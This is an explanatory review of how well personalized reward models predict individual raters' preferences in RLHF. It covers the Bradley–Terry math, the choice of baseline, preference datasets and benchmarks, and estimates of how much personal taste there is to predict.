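# How well personalized reward models predict individual raters' preferences

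## What it means to predict one rater better than an average model does

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, which should be higher for responses that people are more likely to prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a chatbot's answers, developers train a reward model to predict those judgments, and they then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. Developers usually train one pooled model on everyone's judgments, ignoring who made each one. A personalized reward model also takes the person's identity as an input, so it can score the same answer higher for one person than for another.

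Researchers who report that a personalized model "works" can mean several different things, some of which have little to do with individual taste. Distinguishing them requires some math.

### From choices to scores

A rater is a person whose judgments a dataset records under a stable identifier. The data usually consists of comparisons, in which one rater reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes interfaces that also ask how strong the preference is, on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle or an eight-point scale without one. Developers commonly discard the strength and keep only which response won. The winning response may be incorrect or even bad, since the rater only judged it better than the other one.

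Other datasets collect ratings, which researchers later turn into comparisons. The best-known example in work on personalization is PRISM, a public dataset of judgments by 1,500 people from 75 countries. Each participant typed an opening prompt, saw answers from up to four language models, and rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" without seeing the underlying 1–100 score, according to *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study with some of the same people. Four answers with four different ratings yield six comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey, gives a typical comparison from PRISM. When asked who the South African president is, one model replied "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The participant preferred GPT-4's answer.

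To learn from such choices, nearly all reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns two scores into a probability. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The probability that a rater prefers y to another response y′ is then

P(y preferred to y′ | x) = σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ converts the difference between two responses' scores into a probability between 0 and 1 that the rater prefers the first. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88%, and a deficit of 1 gives 27%. Adding ten to every response's score leaves each probability unchanged because only the difference matters, so scores are meaningful only relative to each other.

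Training usually starts from an existing language model, with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number. For each comparison, the developers compute a penalty, −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) ). The penalty is about 0.13 if the model gave the chosen response an 88% chance, and about 2.1 if it gave that response a 12% chance. Training adjusts the model's parameters to minimize the average penalty, which amounts to finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable.

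Researchers then test the model on comparisons they kept out of training. For each comparison, the model predicts that the rater preferred the response with the higher score. Its held-out accuracy is the share of these predictions that are correct, which would average 50% with random guessing.

### What goes missing with the rater's name

The formula above includes the prompt and the two responses but not the rater. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) explains that the model therefore fits the average of all raters' individual probabilities, which removes the differences between raters. According to *PEBS* (2026), the pooled fit describes an average rater who matches no individual.

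In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call the rater's identity a "hidden context", information that affects the judgments but never reaches the model. They imagine a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers. Most of the customers come from high-income families and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. A reward model trained on the pooled feedback learns to score information about the grant low, so the students who need it hear less about it.

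A pooled model can disagree with the majority of raters. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data and a model free to give each response any score, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the probability that a randomly drawn rater prefers the response to a randomly drawn alternative. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Against one of the other two answers picked at random, A wins 60% of the time, B wins 70% and C wins 20%. The pooled model therefore scores B highest and predicts that B beats A, though 60% of raters prefer A. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the Borda count's general tendency to favor broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones.

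### The choosing game

Barreto and colleagues use a game to examine how much knowing a rater's identity can improve the accuracy of predictions. A player chooses between two responses, a rater then judges them, and the player scores a point if the rater agrees. In the first version the player chooses before learning who the rater is, and in the second the player learns this before choosing.

Let p be the probability that a particular rater prefers the first response, and let E stand for the average over raters. A player who chooses blind can do no better than back the response that raters prefer on average, which earns

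max( E p, 1 − E p ).

A player who knows the rater backs whichever response that rater leans towards, and earns

E max( p, 1 − p ).

The second quantity is never smaller than the first. For any one rater, max(p, 1 − p) is at least p and at least 1 − p. Averaging over raters keeps both inequalities, so the second quantity is at least E p and at least 1 − E p, and therefore at least the larger of the two.

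If four raters prefer response A to response B with probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1, the average is 0.65, so A is the best single choice for everybody.

| Rater | Probability of preferring A | Accuracy if the player always picks A | Accuracy if the player knows the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 90% | 90% (picks A) |
| 2 | 0.9 | 90% | 90% (picks A) |
| 3 | 0.7 | 70% | 70% (picks A) |
| 4 | 0.1 | 10% | 90% (picks B) |
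| Average | 0.65 | 65% | 85% |

Knowing the rater adds 20 points by improving predictions for the fourth rater, and changes nothing for the other three. No predictor could gain the remaining 15 points, even with complete information about these people, because their own choices are not always consistent.

If the fourth rater's probability were 0.6 instead of 0.1, the average would rise to 0.775, and both players would be right 77.5% of the time. The raters would still differ in how strongly they prefer A, but all four would lean toward it, so both players would make the same predictions. A personalized model can gain accuracy only on comparisons where a rater leans against the pooled prediction, and the gain is larger when the lean is stronger. On a single comparison, it is 80 percentage points for a rater who disagrees with the pooled prediction 90% of the time and 10 points for one who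 disagrees 55% of the time.

Pooled judgments alone cannot show how much knowing the rater could improve predictions. A might win 65% of the pooled judgments because each of four raters prefers it with probability 0.65, in which case knowing which rater is judging would not help. Barreto and colleagues give a more extreme example, a subjective question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. If each person holds a fixed view, knowing who is asking raises accuracy from 51% to 100%, but if everyone is nearly indifferent and picks the first answer 51% of the time, accuracy stays at 51%.

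Personalization can also do harm when raters agree. Barreto and colleagues show that if everyone has the same preferences, a model that can tell people apart has no better solution than one that can't, and generally needs more data to reach the same accuracy. Unlike the players in the game, who know each rater's probabilities for certain, a real model has to estimate them.

### Two baselines

Researchers compare a personalized model with one of two baselines. The first is an off-the-shelf reward model or language model, used without training on the dataset in question. The second is a pooled model, trained on the same raters' comparisons as the personalized model but without information about who made them. Only the comparison with the pooled model isolates individual preference.

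An off-the-shelf model has no information about the individual rater or about the dataset, such as what sort of prompts these people write, how long the answers run, and what the raters as a group tend to like. It may have been trained on longer answers or on the judgments of professional raters following written instructions. Any training on the new data will correct some of this mismatch, so a personalized model will improve on the off-the-shelf one even if every rater in the dataset has identical tastes. The pooled model is trained on the same data as the personalized model but without rater identities. The personal gain is the personalized model's held-out accuracy minus the pooled model's on the same comparisons.

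In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) show how much a personalized model's measured gain can depend on the baseline. They used 200 raters from Community Alignment, a dataset covering five countries, with a median of 225 comparisons per rater. Their model gives each rater a set of weights made of a shared part and a personal part. It beat the off-the-shelf reward model they started from by 3.0 percentage points, a respectable margin in this field. Setting every rater's personal part to zero, which leaves a single model for everyone, changed accuracy by 0.07 points, well within the noise, so the improvement came from the shared part.

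The pooled baseline also has to be strong. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, predicted the choices of PRISM participants and found that information about the individual added at most 0.13 points to their pooled model, while replacing that model with a stronger pooled one added 1.11 points. If the pooled baseline is weak, a personalized model can pick up general regularities that the baseline missed, and these can be mistaken for personal ones.

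A pooled model can still capture some differences between raters. Kirk and colleagues point out that people's prompts partly sort them by preference, so a model trained on pooled judgments can learn that a certain kind of question calls for a certain kind of answer. This may matter a good deal in PRISM, where participants wrote their own prompts. The personal gain therefore measures what the rater's identity adds beyond the information in the prompt, and it may understate how much raters differ.

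### Known raters and new ones

Halpern and colleagues list three ways in which a reward model has to generalize beyond its training data: to unseen responses, to unseen prompts, and from the people who supplied judgments to a wider population. The third divides the study of personalization into two cases, known raters and new raters. A known rater contributed comparisons during training, and the model is tested on other comparisons by the same person. A new rater contributed none during training. Barreto and colleagues call generalization to known raters "intra-user" and generalization to new raters "inter-user".

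Most people who use a chatbot will be new raters. A personalized model typically has a large part that all raters share and a small part for each person, so developers can freeze the shared part and fit only the small part to a new rater's first few comparisons. If a new rater has made no comparisons, the small part can't be fitted, so the method that Kirk and colleagues tested uses a generic profile that captures common preferences across the training raters.

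New raters are harder to predict in one respect, since the part of the model shared across raters may not capture what distinguishes them. Barreto and colleagues derived a bound on the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error across the whole population. With a fixed group of raters, collecting more comparisons from each one lowers the bound only to a level above zero, and lowering it further requires more raters.

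Eldagla and colleagues fitted their model on 140 raters and tested it on 60 others. Using only the shared part, with no judgments from those 60 people, the model beat the off-the-shelf model by 2.9 points. So a margin of that size over an off-the-shelf model doesn't show that a model has learned anything about individuals.

Whether a personalized reward model is worth building depends on how much individual preference the best pooled model leaves unpredicted and how many judgments a person has to give before a personalized model can capture it. These two quantities depend on each other. Suppose a model is given a rater's judgments on three comparisons of the same kind and from then on predicts whichever type of answer won at least two. For the fourth rater in the table, who picks B nine times in ten, it will predict B 97% of the time. For a rater who prefers A with probability 0.55, it will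 predict B more than four times in ten, and its accuracy will be about 51%, compared with 55% for a pooled model that always predicts A.

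## Choosing data that records who made each judgment

Researchers can estimate these two quantities only from data that identifies the raters, and much preference data does not. Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, a common benchmark, has 169,352 comparisons from 115 people. But it contains only aggregated preferences (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*), so researchers cannot train or test a personalized model on it.

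Besides identifying raters, a dataset needs enough judgments from each one to both train and test a model. If a rater made only three, none are left for testing after the model has learned from them. When several raters judge the same responses, it is possible to see directly whether they disagree. Otherwise, their choices may differ only because they saw different questions. Raters who write their own prompts care about the answers, but their tastes are harder to separate from their topics. The candidate responses also limit which preferences can show up, because raters can only choose between them.

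### Real raters

PRISM covers the widest range of people. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited English speakers through Prolific, a crowdwork site. They matched the British and American groups to census figures and spread the rest across world regions. They asked each person to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about something tied to their values, and two about something controversial in their community. The study used 21 models. After the opening turn, only the model the participant had rated highest continued the conversation, giving two answers to rate at each later turn. The researchers capped answers at 50 words to keep length from affecting the ratings, and they gave no guidelines about what makes an answer good.

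The median PRISM participant completed six conversations and rated responses in 19 turns. Participants wrote their own prompts, so there is almost no overlap between raters. PRISM is therefore good for testing whether a model can handle many kinds of people, including new raters, but it has little data on each person. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes PRISM as too small to model individual raters effectively.

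Counting pairs also overstates how much information PRISM contains about each person. The six pairs from an opening turn all concern one question, and a careless rating of one answer affects three of them. The pairs from later turns compare answers from a single model. Kirk and colleagues found that those answers were more alike in style and content and were rated more similarly.

Community Alignment has more data per person. Zhang and colleagues hired 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India through a data-labeling company and told them to rely only on their own opinions. The median person completed 26 conversations, picking a favorite from four responses at every turn, and 66% of the data is in languages other than English. The dataset counts each choice as one comparison, for a total of 233,319 and a median of 67 per person. Since each choice shows that the favorite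 beat three others, the median rater supplies about 200 pairwise comparisons. According to *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026), the order of the three losing responses remains unknown, whereas PRISM's 1–100 scores rank all the responses and give the margins between them.

Raters in Community Alignment first judged responses to prompts that the researchers supplied, then wrote their own prompts. At least ten people judged the same responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so the data show how opinion divides. A language model generated the supplied prompts and was instructed to avoid politics, health, misinformation and several other sensitive subjects. Raters may therefore disagree less on the 2,582 prompts than they would on those subjects.

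Zhang and colleagues call theirs the first preference dataset with this kind of overlap. But according to *ResponseRank* (2025), MultiPref, a smaller dataset, also identifies its annotators and has four annotations for each of 10,461 pairs of responses. To take a smaller sample of such data, *ResponseRank* selects annotators and keeps all their comparisons, because sampling comparisons at random can leave some annotators with only one.

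Two other datasets come from people who were not in a study of personalization. In Reddit TL;DR, workers chose between two summaries of a Reddit post, and the public data includes their worker IDs. Dong and colleagues used the five most active workers, who had each judged enough pairs to compare training on 30, 100 and 300 of them. Five people are enough to show whether more data about an individual helps, but too few to tell us much about a wider population. These five also mostly agreed with one another, and their taste in summaries may not apply to chatbot answers.

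Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors ask a question and choose between answers from two unnamed models. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) starts from 33,000 of its conversations with 13,383 users, about 2.5 per user. The questions are real, but many visitors come to test the models, and most leave too few judgments to learn from.

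Smaller studies can collect more judgments per person by recruiting fewer people. For *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 trained evaluators each made 100 judgments of helpfulness, and 21 each made 100 judgments of harmlessness. Each task had 700 conversations, so each conversation received three judgments on average. Even fewer studies have raters repeat judgments, which is the only direct way to measure a rater's consistency. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which has 821 judgments from 87 people, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons three days later and preferred the same response 68% of the time.

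| Dataset | Raters | Judgments per rater | Overlap | Who wrote the prompts | Candidate responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 | Median of 6 conversations and 19 turns | Almost none | The raters | Up to four models, then two samples from the favorite |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | Median of 26 conversations and 67 choices among four | Ten or more raters on 2,582 prompts | A language model, then the raters | One model, told to vary the values expressed; one default answer in the first turn |
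| Reddit TL;DR | 5 in Dong and colleagues' version | Hundreds or more | Some | Reddit users, as posts | Two summaries |
| Chatbot Arena | 13,383 | Average of 2.5 | Almost none | The raters | Two unnamed models |
| PERSONAJUDGE | 21 per task | 100 | About three raters per conversation | Taken from Anthropic's dataset | Taken from Anthropic's dataset |

### Why the candidate responses matter

A rater's choice reveals a taste only if the candidates differ in the relevant way. Suppose that rater i's score for a response is the pooled score r(x, y) plus w_i · t(y), where t(y) measures some trait of the response, such as how religious it is, and w_i is the rater's liking for that trait. The Bradley–Terry formula then becomes

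P(rater i prefers y to y′) = σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) + w_i · [ t(y) − t(y′) ] ).

If both responses are equally religious, the bracket is zero, so w_i drops out and the choice reveals nothing about it. A small difference reveals little about w_i. Suppose two responses have equal pooled scores, and one rater has w = 2 and another has w = −2. If the responses differ by 1 on the trait, the first rater picks the more religious one 88% of the time and the second picks it 12% of the time. If the responses differ by only 0.1, the rates are 55% and 45%, and it takes many choices to tell the raters apart. Fisher information, the standard measure of how much one choice reveals about w_i, is the squared difference in the trait times p(1 − p), where p is the probability of picking the more religious response. It is 0.105 in the first case and 0.0025 in the second, so it takes about 42 comparisons of the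 similar responses to learn as much about w_i as from one comparison of the distinct ones.

Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model that writes the candidate answers almost never produces a religious one, the dataset will not show which users would have preferred it.

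To see how often this happens, they surveyed people and tested models on the same 60 everyday requests, such as "What are some productivity hacks?" The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 people in each of the five countries, 15,000 in total. Each person saw 20 requests, with four possible answers to each. One was the default answer of Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model from Meta. The researchers picked the other three by hand so that two sat at opposite ends of a value dimension and one was balanced.

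Most of the sets varied along one of two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values (religion, family, authority) to secular-rational ones, and the second from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression. The researchers coded the hand-picked answers as 0, 0.5 or 1 along the dimension and averaged each person's choices. Then 21 language models answered the same requests, 20 times each, and a judge built on GPT-4o compared every answer with the balanced one. The judge matched the researchers' labels 80% to 91% of the time, depending on language and dimension.

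People's averages varied widely within every country. In English, the models' averages fell almost entirely in the corner that combines secular-rational and self-expression values, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models align with only 41% of human preferences. This figure is the share of people whose average on each dimension was at least as high as the lowest model average on that dimension. It does not mean that the models would give the preferred answer 41% of the time.

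The main analysis also excludes every choice of the default Llama answer, which participants picked 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. The researchers excluded these choices because the default usually fell on the same side as one of the hand-picked answers, which unbalanced the options. When they included them, people's averages moved toward self-expression, but the spread between traditional and secular-rational values stayed balanced.

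The exclusion also leaves few choices per person. About 14 of each American's 20 requests concerned the two dimensions. If these split evenly, each dimension had seven, and fewer than three of those remained on average after the exclusion. Averages of so few choices vary widely even among people with identical tastes, whereas each model's average covers all the requests. Some of the contrast between varied people and uniform models is therefore probably noise.

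Counting what the models wrote avoids this problem. The usual way to produce candidates is to sample several answers from a model independently, with a temperature setting that controls how random the wording is. When the researchers drew four answers this way at a temperature of 1, the set contained at least one traditional answer for 15% of requests and at least one survival answer for 30%, averaged across models. When they instead asked for all four answers in a single prompt and told the model that the answers should "represent diverse values," the shares rose to 60% and 53%. They call this method negatively correlated sampling, because one kind of answer in a set makes another of the same kind less likely.

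Next they tested whether the variety helps a model learn a preference. They took opening prompts from PRISM, 5,463 for training and 608 for testing, and prepared three versions of the candidate answers. The first had four independent samples from Llama-3.3-70B, the second had PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and the third had four deliberately varied answers from Llama-3.3-70B. A GPT-4o judge, rather than a human rater, chose the candidate that best expressed a target value, simulating a rater who cared only about that value.

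The researchers trained or prompted two Llama models on these choices, using four methods that ranged from showing ten examples in the prompt to reinforcement learning. The same judge then compared the adapted model's answers with the original model's. A win rate of 50% means the adaptation had no effect. The table gives the results for the smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, trained with direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of chosen and rejected answers.

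| Target value | Independent samples from one model | PRISM's answers from 21 models | Deliberately varied answers from one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

The varied candidates did better than PRISM's across all methods and both models, except when the small model was prompted with examples of survival values. So one model with the right instruction produced more useful variety than 21 models without it. On 120 comparisons that the researchers labeled by hand, the judge scored only 86% on the traditional dimension and 78% on the survival one. But it made the choices for all three versions, so its errors are unlikely to explain the gap between them.

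The judge is a simulated rater with one strong, fixed preference, so the experiment shows that ordinary candidates can hide such a preference but does not measure how many real people have one. Community Alignment uses the varied candidates with real raters, but the gain from personalization on such data may be larger than in everyday use. If an ordinary chatbot would almost never have written the religious answer, a rater's taste for it has little effect on choices between the chatbot's usual answers.

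### How filtering changes the scores

Another way to get informative comparisons is to discard the uninformative ones. Ryan and colleagues did this to Chatbot Arena and PRISM to create PersonalRewardBench, a benchmark for personalized reward models. They first kept only users with at least five pairs. Then they used GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations where users could not reasonably disagree about the answer. This filter was 83% accurate on examples the researchers had labeled by hand. Five language models then judged each remaining pair with the responses shown in both orders, and the researchers dropped the pairs on which all five agreed, since the choice was either obvious or probably a user's mistake. They also removed PRISM pairs with ratings less than 10% apart.

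| What remains | Chatbot Arena pairs (users) | PRISM pairs (users) |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 33,000 (13,383) | 68,371 (1,396) |
| Users with five or more pairs | 10,092 (1,004) | 52,580 (1,294) |
| Personalizable conversations | 3,927 (353) | 26,663 (734) |
| Pairs that divided the five judges | 1,338 (131) | 16,705 (720) |

The starting figure for PRISM matches Kirk and colleagues' count of rated responses, so it is probably not a count of pairs. For Chatbot Arena, 1% of users remain.

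The last filter lowers scores by design. Suppose a language model agrees with the users on 80% of the pairs that the five judges found easy and 55% of the others. If two-thirds of the pairs are easy, removing them lowers the same model's accuracy from about 72% to 55%. In Ryan and colleagues' tests, three off-the-shelf Llama models scored between 52% and 57% on the filtered data, and the largest of them had served as one of the five judges. The filter removes the comparisons that models like these get right, so it probably hurts them more than models trained on the users' choices. If so, the advantage of any trained model, pooled or personalized, over an off-the-shelf one will look larger than it is on unfiltered data.

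People may also not disagree about a pair of answers that language models disagree about, because the answers may be so close that each user is nearly indifferent. The filter also removes some questions of taste. For example, it discarded "Name films like the video game Factorio" because the judges all agreed on the better answer, though the question is surely a matter of opinion. PersonalRewardBench is best for comparing methods on hard cases, and is a poor guide to how often personalization would matter.

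### Simulated raters

Programs can supply as many judgments as a researcher wants. P-SOUPS, a dataset from *Personalized Soups* (2023), has six simulated raters. According to *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024), GPT-4 compared answers from a small language model, Tulu-7B, while following one of six instructions. One instruction was to choose the answer that an elementary school student could easily understand, and another was to choose the one that only a PhD student in the field could understand. The other four set concise answers against thorough ones and friendly answers against unfriendly ones. Dong and colleagues note that this design causes the near-universal disagreement in P-SOUPS. To predict one of these raters, a model mainly has to work out which of the six instructions the rater is following. Testing on P-SOUPS can reveal that a method is broken,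 but success there is weak evidence that the method can predict real people's preferences.

Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024), in *PersonalLLM*, create raters with a formula. They collected 10,402 open-ended prompts, had eight language models answer each one, and scored all the answers with ten existing reward models. A simulated rater is a set of ten weights, and its score for a response is

R_i(x, y) = w_i1 · RM_1(x, y) + … + w_i10 · RM_10(x, y),

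where RM_1 to RM_10 are the ten reward models. With just two of them, suppose response A scores 1 and 0, and response B scores 0 and 2. A rater with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 gives A 0.8 and B 0.4, and prefers A. A rater with equal weights gives A 0.5 and B 1, and prefers B. The researchers draw the weights at random from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces positive numbers that add up to 1. Its parameter α controls how much the raters differ. When α is very small, almost all of a rater's weight falls on one reward model, and when it is large, the weights even out and everyone has similar tastes.

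The more common approach, persona prompting, describes a person to a language model and asks what that person would prefer. Zollo and colleagues compared the two approaches and found that a single answer won a majority for about half of the prompts among their 1,000 formula-based raters, and for close to 90% among 500 written personas. At least five of the eight answers were someone's favorite for about 60% of prompts with the formula and 30% with personas.

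Greater disagreement among the simulated raters doesn't make them more realistic, and the researchers do not claim to depict human behavior faithfully. They compare their benchmark to ImageNet, an image-recognition test whose tasks were artificial but where progress carried over to real applications. The comparison is limited because each simulated rater follows a formula and always makes the same choice, while people waver, and because the raters differ only in how they weight ten fixed scores. A personalized model with the same structure, a set of shared scores and a few weights per person, therefore has an advantage that it might not have with real raters.

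*PERSONA* (2024) builds personas more carefully. It starts with individual records from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey, which preserve realistic combinations of traits, and uses GPT-4 to fill in the personal details. The resulting population resembles the country on paper, and many studies do less than this. *Whose Personae?* (2025) reviewed 63 persona studies and found that 35% explicitly discussed whether their personas were representative.

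Simulated raters with realistic demographics may not judge as people do. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), three human annotators marked about 20% of the recorded facts about a user as relevant, while language models marked 40% to 60%. The humans rated the quality of personalized answers 3.2 on average and Llama-3.3-70B rated it 4.0, and the correlation between their rankings was only 0.38. Language models that stand in for raters may therefore overestimate how much personal details matter.

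### Preferences written from a rubric

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) has a name similar to that of Ryan and colleagues' benchmark but is built differently. It uses LaMP-QA, a collection of real users' questions, each with a rubric listing the points the asker wanted the answer to address. Gemini-3-Flash wrote 2,830 pairs of answers, which the users never saw. In each pair, one answer follows the rubric and the other deliberately avoids it, and a model is correct if it scores the first higher.

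Five annotators checked the results, and the researchers regenerated the answers that fell short. On a five-point scale, the chosen answers averaged 4.84 to 4.93 for following the rubric across the three subject areas, and the rejected ones 1.44 to 1.49. The chosen answers also scored higher for helpfulness, though by less, averaging at least 4.89 against 4.30 to 4.55. The two therefore differ somewhat in general quality, although Ma and colleagues say they differ only in how well they suit the user.

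This helps to explain why models that know nothing about the user can score up to 76%. Ma and colleagues attribute these scores to overlap between what individual users want and what most people want, such as clear structure and practical advice. The best of these models, Gemini-3-Flash, had written the answers, and it reached 98% to 99% when given the rubrics. The researchers also trained a simple classifier using only the frequency of common words such as articles and prepositions, and it was right 61% to 65% of the time. They take this as evidence against a stylistic shortcut, but it is well above the 50% expected from guessing.

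A model's score on Personalized RewardBench therefore has to be compared with its score without the user's history, not with 50%. Any improvement would show that the model can infer what a person needs from their past questions, but not that it can learn from their choices, because each user contributes a single question and there are no earlier comparisons to learn from.

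## Estimating how much individual preference there is to predict

The room for personalization is the gap between a pooled model's accuracy and the ceiling, the highest accuracy any predictor could reach given a rater's inconsistency. To estimate this gap before fitting a personalized model, researchers must separate the preferences that raters share, the stable preferences particular to each rater, and the variation when the same rater judges the same items again.

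### Three parts of a judgment

Suppose that rater i gives response y a score on a scale, and write the score as

s_i(y) = g_i + r(y) + d_i(y) + e.

Here g_i is how generously the rater scores in general, r(y) is how much raters like the response on average, d_i(y) is how much this rater's stable liking for it differs from that average, and e is whatever varies from one occasion to the next. A comparison subtracts one response's score from another's, so g_i cancels. A pooled model can learn r, a personalized model can also learn d_i, and no model can predict e.

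When several raters judge the same responses, averaging their scores isolates r. The spread around the average comes from both d_i and e. Separating them requires the same raters to judge the same responses again, because d_i stays the same while e changes.

No large dataset of chatbot comparisons has both several people judging the same items and each person judging them more than once, but psychologists have collected such data on beauty. In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* (Leder, Goller and colleagues, 2016), 95 women rated 100 abstract paintings and 100 male faces on a seven-point scale, then rated them again a week later. Half of the women rated according to their own taste. Their ratings varied for the following reasons.

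| Source of variation | Abstract art | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Raters generally like some images more than others (r) | 15.9% | 44.7% |
| A rater has a stable liking for particular images (d_i) | 46.5% | 25.7% |
| Some raters give higher scores throughout (g_i) | 13.2% | 9.9% |
| Unexplained changes between sessions (e) | 22.6% | 18.2% |

Small differences between the two sessions account for the rest. With a single session, the researchers could have measured only the combined share of variation due to personal taste and inconsistency, which was 69% for art and 44% for faces.

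These shares translate into accuracy if each part roughly follows a bell curve. Remove g_i, and let R be the share of the remaining variance that a predictor knows about. When a rater chooses between two images picked at random, the predictor is right with probability

1/2 + arcsin(√R) / π.

For the paintings, shared taste accounts for 19% of the remaining variance, so a perfect pooled model would be right 64% of the time. Shared and personal taste together account for 73%, so a perfect personalized model would be right 83% of the time. Personalization could therefore add at most about 19 percentage points for paintings. For faces, it could add at most 10 points, because a perfect pooled model would reach 75% and a perfect personalized one 85%.

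The split between shared and individual preference depends on which images the researchers choose. If all the faces are about equally attractive, raters have little shared preference among them, so personal taste accounts for more of the variation in ratings. Leder and colleagues therefore picked images that varied widely in appeal, following a method by the psychologist Hönekopp. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* reports that Hönekopp found only about half of the stable variance in face ratings was shared, and that this share depended heavily on how varied the faces were. The same should hold for chatbots. Two answers from one strong model differ less in quality than answers from a strong model and a weak one, so individual preference should account for a larger share of the variation when a dataset compares answers from one strong model.

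Instructions also affect how much personal taste ratings show. The other half of the women rated the images as they thought other people would. For faces, the shared part rose from 45% to 51% of the variance and the personal part fell from 26% to 19%. Ratings from annotators who follow a company's written guidelines may likewise understate their personal taste.

A quicker check compares raters' agreement with themselves to their agreement with one another. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* uses the correlation between a rater's two sets of ratings as an upper limit on how closely different raters can agree. For judgments of gender, the correlation was 0.87 within raters and 0.79 between them, so little individual variation was left to predict. For dominance, the figures were 0.62 and 0.37.

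### What film ratings cannot separate

The Netflix Prize, a film-rating prediction contest that ended in 2009, had far more data, with over 100 million ratings by 480,189 customers. But each customer rated any given film only once.

*The BellKor Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize* (Koren, 2009) describes Koren's part of the winning entry, which starts with a baseline that ignores how well a particular film suits a particular customer. If the average rating is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* usually gets 0.5 more than average, and Joe usually gives 0.3 less, the baseline predicts that Joe will give *Titanic* 3.9 stars. The full baseline also lets these tendencies change over time and accounts for how many films the customer rated that day.

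The contest scored predictions by root mean squared error, and the square of that error is the variance a model leaves unexplained. Predicting the overall average for every rating gives an error of 1.1296, according to lecture slides by Althoff (2021), so the total variance is 1.276. Koren's best baseline had an error of 0.9278, which leaves 0.861 unexplained. Reaching the Grand Prize level of 0.8563 required models of personal taste and leaves 0.733 unexplained. The baseline therefore explains 33% of the variance, personal taste explains another 10%, and 57% remains unexplained.

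How much of the variance to attribute to the baseline and how much to personal taste is uncertain. Koren found that most of the benefit from counting how many ratings a customer gave that day disappeared once a model included personal taste. Without the count, the baseline's error is 0.9555, its share of the variance falls to 28%, and personal taste's share rises to 14%. Much of the baseline also reflects how generously each customer rates, which cancels out when comparing two films rated by the same customer. Predicting each film's average rating explains only 13% of the variance.

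The remaining 57% combines inconsistency with any taste that the contestants failed to model. Koren noticed that the ratings a customer gives on one day tend to cluster around a single value, perhaps because of mood or because members of a household share an account. But without repeated ratings, nobody can tell how much of the 57% such effects explain. The 10% to 14% is what the best models of the time found, so it is a lower bound on personal taste. Likewise, a personalized reward model's gain is a lower bound on how much individual preference there is to predict.

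### Deriving the ceiling from repeated choices

Repeated comparisons put limits on the ceiling without any model. Take one rater and one comparison, and let m be the probability that the rater picks the response they lean towards, which is at least 1/2. The best possible predictor always backs that response and is right with probability m. If the rater judges the pair twice, and the second choice does not depend on the first, the two choices match with probability

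s = m² + (1 − m)².

Rearranging gives 2s − 1 = (2m − 1)², and therefore

m = (1 + √(2s − 1)) / 2.

A rater who repeats a choice 82% of the time could be predicted with up to 90% accuracy, since 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. This ceiling is above the repeat rate because a lapse on either occasion can cause a mismatch, while a prediction fails only if the rater lapses on the occasion being predicted.

In practice researchers observe only r, the average of s over many comparisons, and m may vary from one comparison to another. The curve that turns s into m is concave (it bends downward), so variation in s can only lower the average of m. The ceiling is highest when all comparisons are equally consistent, in which case it is (1 + √(2r − 1))/2. It is lowest when the rater is certain about some comparisons and tosses a coin on the others. A predictor is then always right about the certain ones and right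 half the time on the others, which is also how often the rater repeats a choice, so the ceiling equals r. In general,

r ≤ ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2r − 1)) / 2.

The three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gives values of r. In each comparison, only one response used the participant's personal memories. Participants could rate a response as much better or slightly better.

| Preference | Same choice after three days | Repeat rate | Ceiling |
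|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 74% to 85% |
| Slight | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 59% to 71% |
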